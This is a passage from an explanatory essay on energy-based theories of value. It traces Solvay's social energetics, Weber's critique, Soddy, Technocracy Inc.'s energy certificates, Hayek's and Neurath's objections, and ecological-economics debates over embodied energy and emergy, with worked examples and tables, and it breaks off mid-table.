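Ostwald dedicated his 1909 book on culture to Ernest Solvay, who had made a fortune from industrial soda. *Ernest Solvay, Max Weber, l'energie, les valeurs et le social* (Saraceno and Seguin, 2017) describes how Solvay entered the Belgian senate in 1892 and looked for a path between liberalism and socialism. He wanted to replace all taxes on economic activity with an inheritance tax, and money with personal accounts in which citizens recorded their debts and credits. He also considered giving people voting rights in proportion to the social value of what they could produce. He aimed to get the greatest possible yield from human energy, for everyone's benefit.

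To turn this aim into a science, Solvay funded an institute of physiology and later an institute of sociology, both in Brussels. His formulas begin with a single living body. Its energy yield R is

R = El / Ec = (Ec − (Ef + Er)) / Ec,

where

- Ec is the energy consumed, mainly in food and oxygen;
- Ef is the energy fixed in the body's tissues, for example during growth;
- Er is the energy rejected in the body's waste;
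- El is the energy liberated by oxidation inside the body.

Physiologists could measure all of these. Ioteyko (1906), a physiologist whom Solvay had recruited, gave round figures for an adult's day in *L'Energetisme Psychique*. The adult takes in 3,290 kilocalories of food, loses 88 in waste and, having stopped growing, fixes almost nothing. That leaves about 3,200, so R is about 0.97. Of this liberated energy, about 2,500 kilocalories become heat, which Solvay called Et, and 705 are available for muscular work, which he called Eu.

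Even this formula contains a decision about what counts as output. It subtracts the energy that goes into building a child's body, so a growing child has a lower yield than an adult. An engineer comparing motors would have no reason to object, but a parent might regard growth as the purpose of the food.

### From a person to a society

Solvay thought that sociology should count only the energy available for work, so he removed the heat. He then observed that people use part of their working energy for their own ends. To find the part that benefits society, he multiplied each person's Eu by a coefficient u, which he called *socio-utilisabilité*, or social usability. Adding up u × Eu over every period of a person's life gives that person's total contribution. For a whole society, with U as the average coefficient and the other letters now standing for totals, the social yield is

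Rs = U × (Ec − [Ef + Er + Et]) / Ec.

This formula is missing subscripts in both the English text of Weber's review and a French translation, *Théories « Energétiques » de la culture*. The version here follows from Weber's definitions of the terms and matches how Ioteyko divides the energy of a single body.

Subtracting the part in brackets from Ec gives the energy available for work. In a society where everyone resembled Ioteyko's adult, this would be about 21% of the energy consumed. The social yield would then be 0.21 × U, so the coefficient U determines where the society falls between zero and the physiological limit of 0.21.

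The result depends heavily on the coefficient. In a hypothetical example, a quarryman and a piano teacher each eat 3,000 kilocalories a day. He has 700 available for work and she has 400. A builder and a music lover agree on these figures but choose different coefficients.

| | Energy for work | Builder's u | Social energy | Music lover's u | Social energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quarryman | 700 | 0.6 | 420 | 0.4 | 280 |
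| Piano teacher | 400 | 0.3 | 120 | 0.9 | 360 |

The quarryman has the higher yield by the builder's coefficients (0.14 against 0.04), and the teacher has the higher yield by the music lover's (0.12 against 0.09). The teacher's yield is higher whenever her coefficient is more than 1.75 times the quarryman's. The 1.75 comes from calorimetry, but calorimetry can't determine whether an hour of piano lessons deserves a coefficient that much higher than an hour of cutting stone.

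Solvay did have a rule for assigning values. According to Weber, a person's worth depends on how much he or she directly or indirectly improves society's energy yield. If that yield is Rs, the rule is circular, because calculating Rs requires everyone's coefficient. Solvay could have avoided this circularity by dropping U and maximizing the plain physical yield, but then an hour of rowing would count the same on a slave ship as on a lifeboat.

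Solvay had more trouble with intellectual work. He admitted that the same amount of energy can go into mental work of very different value, so he proposed to measure the effects of the work instead. He argued that the normal purpose of mental effort is self-preservation, for a society as for an individual, and concluded that such effort normally improves the energy yield. He thought even music did this, by changing oxidation in the brain in a way that helps the body use its energy better. Weber supposed that this meant better digestion. He complained that Solvay had quietly substituted the word "effect" for "value", and asked how one would measure the effect of Raphael's Sistine Madonna.

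Solvay treated consumption in a similar way. He thought people who consume more than the "normal man" may deprive everyone else, but he made an exception for "capable men", whose greater output makes up for the excess. The formula also had to include clothes, housing and education, as additions to or subtractions from the energy consumed. Saraceno and Seguin point out that he did not define how to measure such things.

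### Weber's diagnosis

Weber criticized all this in a several-page footnote to his review of Ostwald. He first set aside two objections that he thought were mistaken. One was that society is too complicated for Solvay's formulas. Weber replied that Solvay could, in principle, cover any situation by adding more variables.

Other readers would object that many of the coefficients are impossible to measure exactly, and some are impossible to measure at all. Weber did not consider this a fundamental error either, because economists also treat needs as if they had exact numerical sizes in the theory of marginal utility, which explains economic choices by how much people want one more unit of a good. He thought this fiction was fully justified. Mikkelsen, his translator, adds that someone with no interest in quantitative methods would hardly have worked through Solvay's formulas in such detail.

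Weber thought the project was worthless because Solvay had put purely subjective value judgements into formulas that looked exact. How socially usable a person is depends on what society ought to be like, and people have countless ideals about that and countless compromises between them. Weber asked whether, and how far, Robespierre, Napoleon, Rockefeller, Goethe, Oscar Wilde and Ivan the Terrible had been "profitable" for society. More data about their metabolism would not help answer that. "Solvay and I must have, for example, totally different coefficients!" he wrote. In the German original, *"Energetische" Kulturtheorien* (1909), the remark is conditional: if such tricks made sense at all, every person making the judgement would need different coefficients.

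Weber also held that all these ideals have equal standing unless someone brings in theology or metaphysics without admitting it. Many philosophers think some ideals are better than others, but Weber's criticism of Solvay doesn't depend on their having equal standing. Even if there is a correct coefficient for Napoleon, anyone defending it would have to show why his reforms mattered more or less than his wars, and the energy formula provides no argument for that.

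### Does a stated coefficient help?

A defender of Solvay could reply that a stated coefficient at least opens the judgement to debate. An employer who pays a quarryman twice as much as a piano teacher has also judged their work, but doesn't have to write down a reason. If a ministry published coefficients of 0.6 for quarrymen and 0.3 for piano teachers, the teachers could demand an explanation, and anyone could calculate how much the numbers would have to change to alter the ranking.

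This is a good argument for publishing weights, but Solvay did not publish any. He wrote that working out how to measure these values was not part of his task, and Saraceno and Seguin call the coefficient the most obscure part of his thought. He also presented it as something for science to calculate, which discourages debate, because people don't normally vote on a measurement. The defence is weaker still for Ostwald's formula, because the power of A + W has no letter of its own, as a coefficient does, and few readers would think of it as something Ostwald had chosen.

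Solvay's own institute had a version of this dispute over wages. The French psychologist Charles Henry used Solvay's formulas to calculate a just wage from each worker's energy yield. He examined Belgian pay statistics collected by Émile Waxweiler, the director of the institute of sociology, and found that almost all the workers earned close to the average. He reasoned that either the workers were all alike or their employers were not paying them according to their capacity. He concluded that human decisions had distorted wages and made them unjust.

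The institute published Henry's study in 1906 with a reply by Waxweiler. Waxweiler argued that a wage is a compromise between what the worker will accept and what the employer can profitably pay. It results from "a conflict of evaluations" and does not measure the worker's energy or intelligence. Henry had treated strikes and deliberate slow working as disturbances in an otherwise exact measurement. Waxweiler considered them an essential part of how wages are set, because workers use them to dispute the value an employer puts on their work.

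## Energy as the unit of a planned economy: Technocracy Inc.

Charles Henry's wage formula in Brussels put an energy value on each worker. In the 1930s an American movement, Technocracy Inc., proposed to abolish wages and money. Every adult in North America would receive the same income in units of energy, and each good would cost the energy used to make it. The technocrats denied having any theory of value, but their pricing rule is close to an energy theory of value, the claim that a good's worth is, or should be, the energy used to make it.

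### Soddy on wealth and debt

The English chemist Frederick Soddy, who won the Nobel Prize in 1921, had already tried to rebuild economics on the physics of energy. In *Wealth, Virtual Wealth and Debt*, first published in 1926, Soddy (1933) separated real wealth from people's claims on it. Real wealth, such as food, fuel and houses, takes energy to make and rots, burns or wears out. A debt is only a claim to such things. He wrote that anyone can see two pigs but nobody can see minus two pigs, although a farmer can owe two pigs he does not have.

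Debts follow the rules of arithmetic, while wealth is subject to thermodynamics, so debts can grow while wealth shrinks. An unpaid debt of 100 at 5% compound interest grows to about 13,000 in a century, while a store of grain that loses 5% a year shrinks from 100 to less than 1. In an earlier work quoted in Resilience's *Capital, debt, and alchemy*, Soddy called the growth of debt "an absurd human convention" that could not hold out permanently against natural law.

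The physics supports the narrower conclusion that claims on real goods can't outgrow the supply of those goods forever. It doesn't determine what a society should do when the claims become too large. A government could cancel debts, let inflation reduce their real value, or make debtors pay for as long as they can, and each policy would hurt different people.

Soddy (1934) applied the same distinction to money in *The Role of Money*. Someone who sells potatoes for a banknote has given up real wealth and holds a claim to be repaid later in other goods. The holder of money is therefore a creditor, and whoever issued it is a debtor. Soddy mainly objected that private banks created new money when they made loans, and so obtained a claim on other people's goods without giving anything up. He wanted the state alone to issue money and to keep the price level constant.

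Soddy did not want to price goods in energy. He thought it "difficult or impossible" to find a physical measure that would fit every kind of wealth, and he counted discovery and human diligence as ingredients of wealth alongside energy. He also left the question of what form human progress should take to other fields. American interest in Technocracy led to the second edition of his 1926 book, where he agreed with the technocrats that machines had made poverty unnecessary. But he admitted that he knew of their energy certificates only at second hand and did not understand them. The technocrats thought he had lost his nerve. *The Energy Certificate* (1938), Technocracy Inc.'s pamphlet setting out the scheme, says that Soddy had come remarkably close, but "ere too late he remembered that he was an English gentleman".

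### The craze of 1932–33

Howard Scott, the movement's leader, appeared in New York's Greenwich Village in 1918. Stories circulated about his engineering career, but most were never confirmed. He befriended the economist Thorstein Veblen, who wanted engineers instead of financiers to run industry. Scott and members of Veblen's circle founded the Technical Alliance in 1919 to survey the country's industry and energy sources, but it broke up two years later.

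The Depression gave Scott a second chance. In 1932 he formed the Committee on Technocracy with Walter Rautenstrauch, an industrial engineer at Columbia University, and the geophysicist M. King Hubbert. They began an energy survey of North America. Scott argued that machines were producing more goods with less labour, so wages could no longer distribute what industry could make. With about 13 million Americans out of work, many people found this convincing. The New York Times ran more than 100 articles mentioning the movement between December 1932 and February 1933. *The Technocrats Magazine* (1933) told readers to expect either 30 million unemployed that year or an income of $20,000 for every family.

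The collapse was just as quick. On 13 January 1933 Scott gave a rambling speech on national radio, full of figures he did not support. Reporters looked into his past, and the American Engineering Council condemned Technocracy as a pseudo-scientific hoax. Rautenstrauch left and the committee fell apart. Scott and Hubbert carried on with a new organisation, Technocracy Inc., whose members wore grey uniforms and saluted Scott as Chief Engineer. It grew for some years, mainly in the western United States and Canada, but Adair found in *The Technocrats 1919-1967* (1970) that the movement had no discernible social or political effect on wider society.

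Hubbert gave the movement most of its technical content. According to the biographical page *M. King Hubbert*, he was its Director of Education until about 1942 and the main author of its textbook, the *Technocracy Study Course*. He was also one of the four editors of *Introduction to Technocracy* (1933), by Ackerman, Ward and colleagues. He later became famous as an oil geologist for predicting that production in any region would rise to a peak and then decline. His oil forecasts and the certificate scheme don't depend on each other.

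### How the energy certificate worked

The procedure has four steps. A central office first measures all the energy that machines convert on the continent. It then deducts what industry needs for operation, repair and expansion, and what communal services need, which include local transport, public health and a minimum of housing space for everyone. After setting aside an allowance for people under 25, it divides the rest equally among adults:

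allowance per adult = (E − D − Y) / N,

where E is the total energy converted in the period, D the deductions, Y the allowances for the young and N the number of adults. As the last step, the office charges for each good according to its energy cost, which is the energy that went into a batch divided by the number of items in it.

The movement's textbook, which the *2010 On Line Technocracy Study Course project* (2010) reproduces, gives an illustrative allowance of 100,000 kilocalories per person per day. That is about 116 kWh, or thirty times the food energy Ioteyko's adult consumed. Driving a Ford for 15 miles would use roughly a gallon of petrol's worth of energy from the allowance, or less if the owner kept the engine in good condition.

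The pamphlet contains a specimen certificate for a worker in the blowing-engine unit of a blast furnace. At 9:05 p.m. on the 205th day of the year, he buys a pair of men's low shoes, size 11E, for 23 units. A machine deducts this from the 13,090 units he has left for the period and punches the new balance, 13,067, into his next certificate. A photoelectric reader records who bought what, when and where. The technocrats expected these records to let planners track demand continuously. They added that, if necessary, officials could use a person's purchases to trace his movements across the continent.

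Unspent units would expire after about two years, when the books closed. Production would follow what people bought, not the total they were allowed to buy. If the allowances were equivalent to four billion tons of coal and people used only three billion, the remaining billion tons would stay in the ground.

This scheme avoided the problem Solvay could not solve, which was how to give each person a coefficient for social usefulness. Technocracy Inc. cut the link between income and contribution, so it had no need to compare the usefulness of a quarryman and a piano teacher.

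### "No values; only measurement"

Technocracy Inc. declared in the pamphlet that "Science and technology have no values; only measurement." But it also contains rules about who gets what, and most of these rules have alternatives that fit the energy accounts equally well.

| Rule | Reason the technocrats gave | An alternative with the same energy total |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares for every adult over 25, women and men alike | Adults will have more than they can use, and equal accounts are simpler to keep | Shares according to need or hours worked |
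| A maintenance allowance below 25 | People study before they begin their years of service | A full share at 18 |
| No saving | Saved claims would upset the balance of production in later periods | Saving with advance notice |
| No giving, lending or selling of certificates | Some people would end up with other people's shares | Gifts up to a limit |
| No private ownership of the means of production | A single organisation has to run the whole system | Cooperatives that report their energy use |

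Conservation of energy requires only that the shares add up to the total. If 100 adults divide 10,000 units, each can take 100, or one can take 5,050 and the others 50 each. The *Technocracy Study Course* rejected human equality as a philosophical idea irrelevant to the design, then made all adult incomes equal to simplify bookkeeping. Equal incomes may well be fair, but bookkeeping is a weak reason for them, because a machine that can deduct purchases from equal incomes can also deduct them from unequal ones.

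The ban on saving has a better technical case. Factories waste less when they run steadily, and if millions of people saved their units and spent them in the same month, demand would swing sharply. An engineer could calculate how much equipment this would leave idle. But a family that wanted to save for a long journey would have to weigh that waste against the journey, and the technocrats had already decided in favour of steady production.

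The largest choice is how much energy to deduct before issuing certificates. Suppose industry converts 1,000 units for each adult, and the office deducts 500 for upkeep and communal services, 100 for expansion and 50 for the young. Each adult gets 350. If the office doubles the amount for expansion, each gets 250 now and perhaps more later. Physics can help to predict how much more, but it can't determine how much people should give up for it. The technocrats came close to acknowledging this in the *Technocracy Study Course*, which called for a system that would let the standard of living be "arbitrarily set as an independent variable". Experts appointed from within the organisation would set it, because the technocrats did not think elections were a good way to fill technical jobs.

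The *Study Course* answers objections to these arrangements by treating the change as the unavoidable result of technical progress, and calls it "irrelevant" whether individuals prefer that goal or another. This claim of inevitability serves as a bridge premise, since people who believe that something will happen anyway may stop asking whether it should. But an inevitable event can still be bad, as a death from old age often is. The forecast was also wrong. The money system did not collapse, and American employment grew greatly after the Second World War while factories became more automated. Adair notes that the movement once made a very specific prophecy, which failed completely.

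### Abundance and the lakeside cabin

The technocrats planned to learn what people wanted from records of their purchases, and did not claim to know what people should want. If more people bought brown shoes than black ones, factories would adjust their production. Planners would still limit the range of goods, since they meant to standardize them and regarded changing fashions in clothes as a racket. Within that range people could choose freely, and because incomes would be equal, everyone's choices would count equally.

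Technocracy Inc. also wrote that the certificate is "not applicable to any society operating under scarcity conditions". Their model was air, which nobody buys or sells because there is plenty for everyone, and they thought any other necessity could become as plentiful. This condition protects the scheme from some easy objections. If factories can make as many shoes as anybody wants, the charge of 23 units doesn't have to limit purchases. It only has to record the energy used, which it does reasonably well.

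But abundant energy does not make everything abundant. Suppose ten holiday cabins stand on the shore of a lake and a hundred identical ones inland. Each takes 40 units of energy a week to build, heat and maintain, so the charge for a week in either kind is 40 units. Two hundred families want a lakeside cabin for the same week in July, and all of them can afford it. The office could choose ten families by lottery, by waiting list, or by giving preference to those with small children. It could also raise the charge until only ten families still wanted to pay, perhaps to 300 units. With equal incomes that might be quite fair, but 260 of the 300 units would then measure the shortage of shoreline, not energy. Doubling the energy supply would not help, because it would create no new shoreline and would make it easier for more families to travel there.

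Technocracy Inc. kept minimum housing outside the certificate, but that would not include a holiday cabin. Public health was also outside the certificate, but surgeons' time would still be scarce if operations were free, so a hospital would still have to decide whom to treat first. Doctors can decide by medical urgency, which is a good rule and is unrelated to how much electricity the operating theatre uses.

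Human labour is a problem throughout the scheme. The technocrats left it out of the accounts because muscles supplied less than 2% of the energy used on the continent. In those accounts, a ditch dug by twenty men with shovels uses almost no energy, while the same ditch dug by a steam shovel uses all the energy in the coal it burns. The *Technocracy Study Course* nevertheless proposes to redesign industry to use the least energy per unit of use or service. Applied strictly, that standard favours the men with shovels. The technocrats would have objected to this result, because they also wanted as little human toil as possible. But that was a second goal, and somebody would have to decide how much coal to burn to spare a man an hour of digging.

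Even the 23 units for the shoes depend on a convention, because cattle supply meat as well as leather. Suppose raising one animal takes 1,000 units, its hide is 7% of its weight and makes ten pairs of shoes, and tanning and shoemaking take 16 units a pair. If the accountant divides the 1,000 units by weight, each pair is assigned 7 of them, for a total of 23. If the accountant treats the hide as a by-product and assigns all 1,000 units to the beef, the total is 16 a pair. Measuring the animal cannot settle which figure is right. The same problem arises in later methods of counting the energy embodied in goods.

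### Hayek: prices, purposes and scattered knowledge

In *The Counter-Revolution of Science* (1952), the Austrian-born economist Friedrich Hayek objected to the whole tradition of social energetics, in which he included Solvay, Ostwald and Soddy. He argued that it wrongly treated things as interchangeable units of energy, when people plan with them according to what each is useful for. A calorimeter can measure the energy in both bread and coal, but a hungry person can use only the bread. The criticism fits Solvay better than Soddy, who had doubted that a common physical measure was possible. The technocrats could reply that they let consumers judge usefulness and used energy only to measure what goods took to produce. That is a fair answer for consumer goods, but it doesn't help a planner decide whether to use scarce copper for telephone lines or motors.

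Hayek was also suspicious of estimates of what an economy could "objectively" produce. He thought such figures described what would be possible if a single mind held all the knowledge scattered among millions of people and could direct everyone's actions. His objection applies to the technocrats' promise of abundance, which they based on the capacity of machines. A steel mill and a shipyard may each be able to double their output, but not necessarily both at once if they depend on the same ore, railways and skilled workers.

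In "Engineers and Planners", a chapter of *The Counter-Revolution of Science*, Friedrich Hayek traced the popularity of economic planning to the way engineers think. An engineer who builds a bridge works towards one purpose and can know nearly everything relevant to the job. Prices reflect what other people could do with the steel he uses, but to him they can look like arbitrary interference with the best technical solution. A society has no such single purpose, and nobody can know nearly everything relevant to planning it.

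His best-known illustration, from a 1945 essay, is about tin. When a source of tin disappears, the price rises, and users everywhere economize without needing to know what happened. A charge based on energy would not rise in this way. If half the world's tin mines flooded, the remaining mines could still use the same energy per ton, so the charge for tin would stay the same and manufacturers would keep ordering as before until stocks ran out. The technocrats' central office would see the shortage in its inventories, but it would have to decide which users should go without, and their purchases at the old charge would not show who could most easily switch to something else.

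As a practical example, the *Study Course* describes the Bell telephone system, in which some 300,000 people ran a very complex network under technical managers who were appointed rather than elected. Bell is good evidence that a huge organisation can coordinate much of its work through plans. But it had a fairly clear purpose, connecting telephone calls, and it bought copper and hired workers at market prices. The example therefore shows less about whether plans could coordinate a continent where one organisation makes everything and has no outside prices to consult.

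The Polish economist Oskar Lange gave a stronger reply to critics of planning in the late 1930s. He proposed that a planning board set provisional prices, then raise them where shortages appeared and lower them where goods piled up. Hayek doubted that a board could do this fast enough for millions of different goods. Even if Lange was right, a technocrat could not adopt his method without giving up the central idea of the certificate, that goods are priced by energy, because the price of tin would rise when the mines flooded even if the energy needed to produce it had not changed.

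### Neurath: planning without a single unit

Otto Neurath, an Austrian philosopher and economist who helped found the Vienna Circle, objected to an energy unit for a different reason. He was a socialist who strongly supported planning, but he wanted it done "in kind", with planners comparing lists of tons of coal, hours of work, numbers of houses and rates of illness without converting them into money, labour hours or energy. He thought no single unit could represent everything that matters in a choice between two plans.

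His example, from a 1928 book, was a choice between using more coal and more human effort. If planners expect water power or solar heat to replace coal, they can burn coal freely and spare the workers. If they fear that a later generation will freeze for lack of fuel, they may ask for more work now and save the coal. Planners can measure the tons of coal and hours of work, but the choice also depends on their forecast of future energy supplies and on how much they care about people not yet born.

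This choice hardly appears under the certificate system. Suppose one plan for a town takes 100 tons of coal and 500 hours of work, and another takes 60 tons and 900 hours. Energy accounting ranks the second plan higher because it counts the 40 tons of coal saved but not the 400 extra hours of work. Neurath would have shown people both plans, with all four numbers, and asked them to choose.

The economist Ludwig von Mises wrote his 1920 paper on socialist calculation partly as an attack on Neurath. He accepted that a household can compare a few goods directly, but argued that the planners of an industrial economy can't, because they have to choose among countless combinations of machines, materials and intermediate products. Planners may be able to compare two complete plans for a town at a glance, but somebody first has to rule out thousands of wasteful ways to make the pipes. Neurath never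 gave a convincing procedure for that. His defenders can answer that money solves the problem only for things that have a price, and that people who will need coal in a hundred years can't bid for it today.

Hayek treated calculation in kind and energetics as two versions of the same engineering mistake. But Neurath was closer to Hayek than to Scott on the question of a unit, because he and Hayek both denied that a physical quantity could rank the uses of a society's resources. In the 1940s Neurath criticized technocrats for believing in a single best plan and for wanting to give special authority to the experts who would choose it. He thought that several plans would usually be reasonable, and that the people affected should choose among them.

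## Energy as price and energy as limit: the dispute in ecological economics

Energy accounting became popular again after the 1973 Arab oil embargo, this time among ecologists and a few economists. Some of them revived the energy theory of value and looked for evidence that prices already follow the energy used to make things. Others thought that energy could not explain prices but that thermodynamics limits how large an economy can grow and how long it can last. People often confuse the two claims, partly because the same small group of writers argued about both. But someone can accept that fuel and ore limit the economy and still think a painting is worth more than the energy that went into it.

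### Embodied energy

The embodied energy of a good is all the energy used directly and indirectly to make it. A loaf of bread embodies the gas burned in the baker's oven, the diesel burned in the farmer's tractor, and a share of the energy used to build the tractor. Costanza and Neill (1984) compared embodied energy to the energy needed to pump water into a reservoir, which they treated as an index of the available energy stored in the raised water. The index works only if all the pumps are equally efficient. A leaky pump may use twice as much electricity as a new one to raise the same water to the same height. The water then has twice the embodied energy but can't do any more work.

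Steel mills need coal and coal mines need steel, so nobody can trace these inputs one at a time. Analysts use an input-output table, which records how much every industry buys from every other, and write one equation for each industry:

direct energy used + energy embodied in purchases = energy embodied in output.

Solving the equations together gives each product's energy intensity, which is its embodied energy per dollar. If prices were exactly proportional to embodied energy, every product would have the same intensity.

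In a hypothetical economy with one farm and one bakery, the farm burns 20 units of fuel to grow grain, which it sells to the bakery for $10. The bakery burns another 10 units and sells bread for $30. The grain embodies 2 units of fuel per dollar. The bread embodies the 30 units burned at both stages, or 1 unit per dollar, so prices here are not proportional to embodied energy.

This calculation leaves out the workers, who also need energy to live. Suppose the farm pays $2 in wages, the bakery pays $16, and the workers spend all of it on bread. A dollar of labour then embodies as much energy as a dollar of bread. If g is the intensity of grain and b the intensity of bread and labour, the equations are

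- farm: 20 + 2b = 10g
- bakery: 10 + 10g + 16b = 30b.

The solution is g = b = 2.5. Moving the system boundary has made prices exactly proportional to embodied energy, although nobody has burned more fuel or changed a price.

### Emergy, wool and mutton

Howard Odum wanted to trace inputs further back than fuel. His measure, emergy (spelled with an "m"), is all the available energy of one kind, normally sunlight, that nature and people use up to make something. Its unit is the solar emjoule. It takes many joules of sunlight to make a joule of a fuel such as coal, and several joules of fuel to make a joule of electricity, so a joule of electricity has much more emergy than a joule of coal.

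Odum's emergy accounting assigns the whole input of a process to each of its joint products. If a hypothetical sheep farm uses 120,000 solar emjoules to produce mutton containing 40 joules and wool containing 10, the mutton and the wool are each assigned all 120,000, because nobody can have the wool without keeping the whole sheep. An ordinary energy analyst would divide the input between the two, perhaps by their energy content.

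| Method | Mutton | Wool | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input divided by energy content | 96,000 | 24,000 | 120,000 |
| Emergy | 120,000 | 120,000 | 240,000 |

The emergy figures for the mutton and wool add up to twice what went into the farm. To avoid this double counting, emergy analysts do not add joint products together when they meet again later, so a shepherd who eats the mutton and wears the wool has used 120,000 solar emjoules. If the farmer instead cuts one product into portions, its emergy is divided among them, and two equal portions of mutton get 60,000 each. An analyst therefore has to decide whether leg and shoulder are portions of one product or separate products, and treating them as separate doubles the emergy of each.

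The rule gives a third figure for the energy that goes into a pair of leather shoes. If the hide carries the full 1,000 units it took to raise the animal, the shoes take 116 units instead of the earlier 23 or 16.

Full assignment is a sensible way to record dependence, since a farmer who loses the sheep loses both the wool and the meat. It would be a poor theory of prices, because a British sheep farmer may get less for a fleece than it costs to shear, while the carcass sells for many times as much. But Odum did not regard market prices as the test. Odum (1991) proposed that emergy evaluations could guide a society to public wealth with less trial and error because they use unchanging physical measures. He tied this proposal to his maximum power principle, which concerns what kinds of systems prevail in nature.

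### Costanza's test against American prices

Robert Costanza, who wrote his doctoral thesis under Odum, compared embodied energy with prices in the US economy. He took an input-output model developed at the University of Illinois, added households and government as two more industries, and counted direct inputs of solar energy. Households "produce" labour and "consume" food, housing and cars. *Science* rejected the resulting paper without review, but reconsidered after Costanza and the economist Herman Daly wrote to the editors, and published it in 1980. Costanza recalls in *Toward a sustainable and desirable future* that embodied energy was highly correlated with the dollar value of each industry's output. The correlation almost disappeared when he counted only the fuel an industry burned itself, or left out labour, government and solar energy.

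Robert Herendeen, who had helped develop the Illinois method, challenged this result in 1981. He and Costanza then tested the disputed points together in *Embodied Energy and Economic Value in the United States Economy* (1984), using data from 1963, 1967 and 1972 for 85 industries plus households and government. This time they counted only fossil, hydroelectric and nuclear energy.

Herendeen's main worry had been that the fit was an artefact of the arithmetic. Labour is a large part of every industry's costs, and this shared input might make their energy intensities look alike whatever the facts. To check, Costanza and Herendeen replaced the real labour figures for 1967 with invented ones. In the "mirror image" version, industries that used a lot of labour got a little, and vice versa. The table shows R², the share of the variation in dollar output that a straight-line fit to embodied energy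 explains. It also shows how widely energy per dollar varied among industries, as a multiple of its average.

| Labour figures used | R² | Spread of energy per dollar |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.39 | 1.02 |
| Actual | 0.87 | 0.64 |
| Proportional to value added | 0.83 | 0.65 |
| Fixed share of all inputs | 0.46 | 0.97 |
| Mirror image | 0.01 | 1.22 |

If the artefact explanation were right, any large labour input should have improved the fit, but the mirror image destroyed it. The bakery example shows how adding labour can fail to produce a good fit. If the farm paid $10 in wages and the bakery paid nothing, grain would embody 3.5 units per dollar and bread 1.5, a wider gap than when labour was left out.

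The choice of where to count energy mattered as much as the treatment of labour. Costanza and Herendeen could count energy as entering the economy at the coal mine and oil well, or in the industry that finally burned it. For the 85 industries in 1967, R² was 0.25 with the first method and 0.87 with the second. They preferred the second, and pointed out that economists already treat transport this way. A railway that carries steel sells a transport service, so input-output tables don't record the railway as a consumer of steel. This is a good argument, but no one could have chosen between the methods from the energy data alone.

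Herendeen had also shown mathematically that energy per dollar is the same in every industry only if each industry's direct energy use is proportional to the revenue it has left after paying all the other industries in the table. When the table includes households and government, the remaining revenue is property income, such as profit and interest. In the first bakery example, the farm keeps $8 and burns 20 units, while the bakery keeps $4 and burns 10, so both burn 2.5 units per dollar they keep. Costanza and Herendeen found that property income and fuel use were fairly highly correlated in the real economy too. One likely reason is that industries with a lot of machinery need both large returns on capital and a lot of fuel. The fit therefore reflects a real pattern in American industry, but it does not necessarily mean that energy determines prices.

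R² also overstates the fit because industries differ enormously in size, and a big industry uses more of almost everything, including water, staff and paper. Energy per dollar is a stricter test because it removes the effect of size. In 1967 a dollar's worth of paving embodied about 530,000 British thermal units and a dollar's worth of real estate about 31,000, a seventeenfold difference. Costanza and Herendeen claimed only that the relationship holds for large groups of goods, not for individual transactions, just as the gas laws hold for large numbers of molecules.

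### Why economists were not persuaded

Critics also called the method circular. Costanza used wages and taxes to measure, in dollars, what industries bought from households and government, and then compared the resulting energy figures with dollars. The mirror-image test shows that this doesn't guarantee a good fit. But the energy figures still depend on prices, so they can't be an independent check on whether prices are right. If a union wins higher wages, the method assigns more embodied energy to the goods its members make, even if the factory runs as before.

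An analyst could try to avoid this by measuring the energy of labour directly. The result would depend on whether the analyst counted only the food a worker burns on the job, the food for the worker's family as well, or all the commercial energy that supports them. These choices give figures for one hour of work that range from a few hundred kilocalories to more than 100,000.

The economist David Huettner also raised a problem of double counting. If a worker's petrol counts as consumption and again as an input to labour, the total is too high. Costanza responded by removing ordinary consumption from the economy's final output, which made the accounts consistent. In 1967 the remaining final output was 64% of the usual gross national product and consisted mainly of investment. Everything else people bought, including concert tickets, was counted as a cost of supplying labour.

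Daly found this hard to accept, because in ordinary economics the economy exists to serve people. Costanza and Herendeen called this a philosophical objection to removing humans from their "controlling" position. They replied that the right boundary depends on the purpose of the analysis. For measuring last year's energy costs, they thought it reasonable to treat people as part of the machinery, since those people had already made their choices. They left the question open for forecasts. Their reply is fair for measurement, but a theory of value must include someone who values things.

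Economists' more basic objection is that producers can substitute other inputs for energy. Prices would tend to follow energy if it were the only scarce input, but land, skill and time are scarce too, and producers can often use more of one and less of another. A farmer with expensive land and cheap fuel may heat a greenhouse, while one with cheap land grows the same tomatoes outdoors. Both crops can sell at the same price in the same market, even though they took very different amounts of energy to produce. Prices also depend on what buyers want, and a factory can put a great deal of energy into shoes that nobody will buy.

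Huettner (1976), in *Net Energy Analysis Theoretical and Methodological Considerations*, concluded that decision makers learn little from value weights based on energy. He still gave an economic reason for valuing nature's services even when there is more than enough of them, and wanted to bring ecologists' knowledge into ordinary economic analysis. A report from NREL, the US government's renewable energy laboratory, describes an attempt to optimize economic and thermodynamic efficiency together, which failed because there was no consistent way to weigh the different physical measures of efficiency against each other. The report concludes that energy and entropy theories of value fail like other single-factor theories, such as the labour theory, but that entropy analysis is still useful for improving industrial processes.

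Costanza thought energy differed from labour, land and capital, which all depend on one another, so that none of them is primary. Only energy crosses the earth's boundary in significant amounts, and nothing can replace the ability to do work. This is a good reason to think every product needs energy, but it doesn't show that a product's value is proportional to the energy it needs. Every printed novel needs paper, for example, but readers don't value novels according to how much paper they use.

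Odum disliked Costanza's result for the opposite reason. He thought money left out so much that it couldn't correlate with embodied energy, which he considered the "true" value. Costanza later decided that "energy *cost*" was a more accurate term than "energy value". Cost and price tend to converge in well-behaved markets, and input-output tables record costs, so the correlation is between two measures of cost. He now holds that neither embodied energy nor gross domestic product (GDP) fully measures what contributes to human well-being.

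Treating embodied energy as a cost instead of as value also makes an increase in it bad rather than good. Suppose a mill lets its boilers deteriorate and burns twice as much gas to make the same shirts. Each shirt is now worth more if embodied energy is value, whereas the mill has wasted fuel if embodied energy is a cost.

### Net energy in American law

Net-energy analysis has a more limited purpose. It compares the energy a fuel or power station supplies with the energy people use to obtain it. An oil well that uses more energy than it delivers is a poor source of energy, whether or not energy determines the value of other goods, such as paintings.

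The US Congress adopted the idea in the *Federal Nonnuclear Energy Research and Development Act of 1974*, which President Ford signed on 31 December. Section 5(a)(5) requires officials to consider a proposed technology's "potential for production of net energy", and the requirement was still in the act as amended to December 2020. It sets no minimum ratio and is listed with other principles covering environmental and social consequences, water use and a preference for renewable sources, so officials decide how much net energy should count.

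Officials hardly used it. Monte Canfield audited the new energy research agency for the General Accounting Office (GAO), which checks on federal agencies for Congress. Canfield (1977), in *Net Energy Analysis*, found that only the fossil-fuel office made real use of the method. Solar officials did not trust the studies, and fusion officials had no plant design to analyze. He compared two studies that had used different methods and boundaries. These are the units of energy each one expected from a unit invested:

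| Technology | Study A | Study B |
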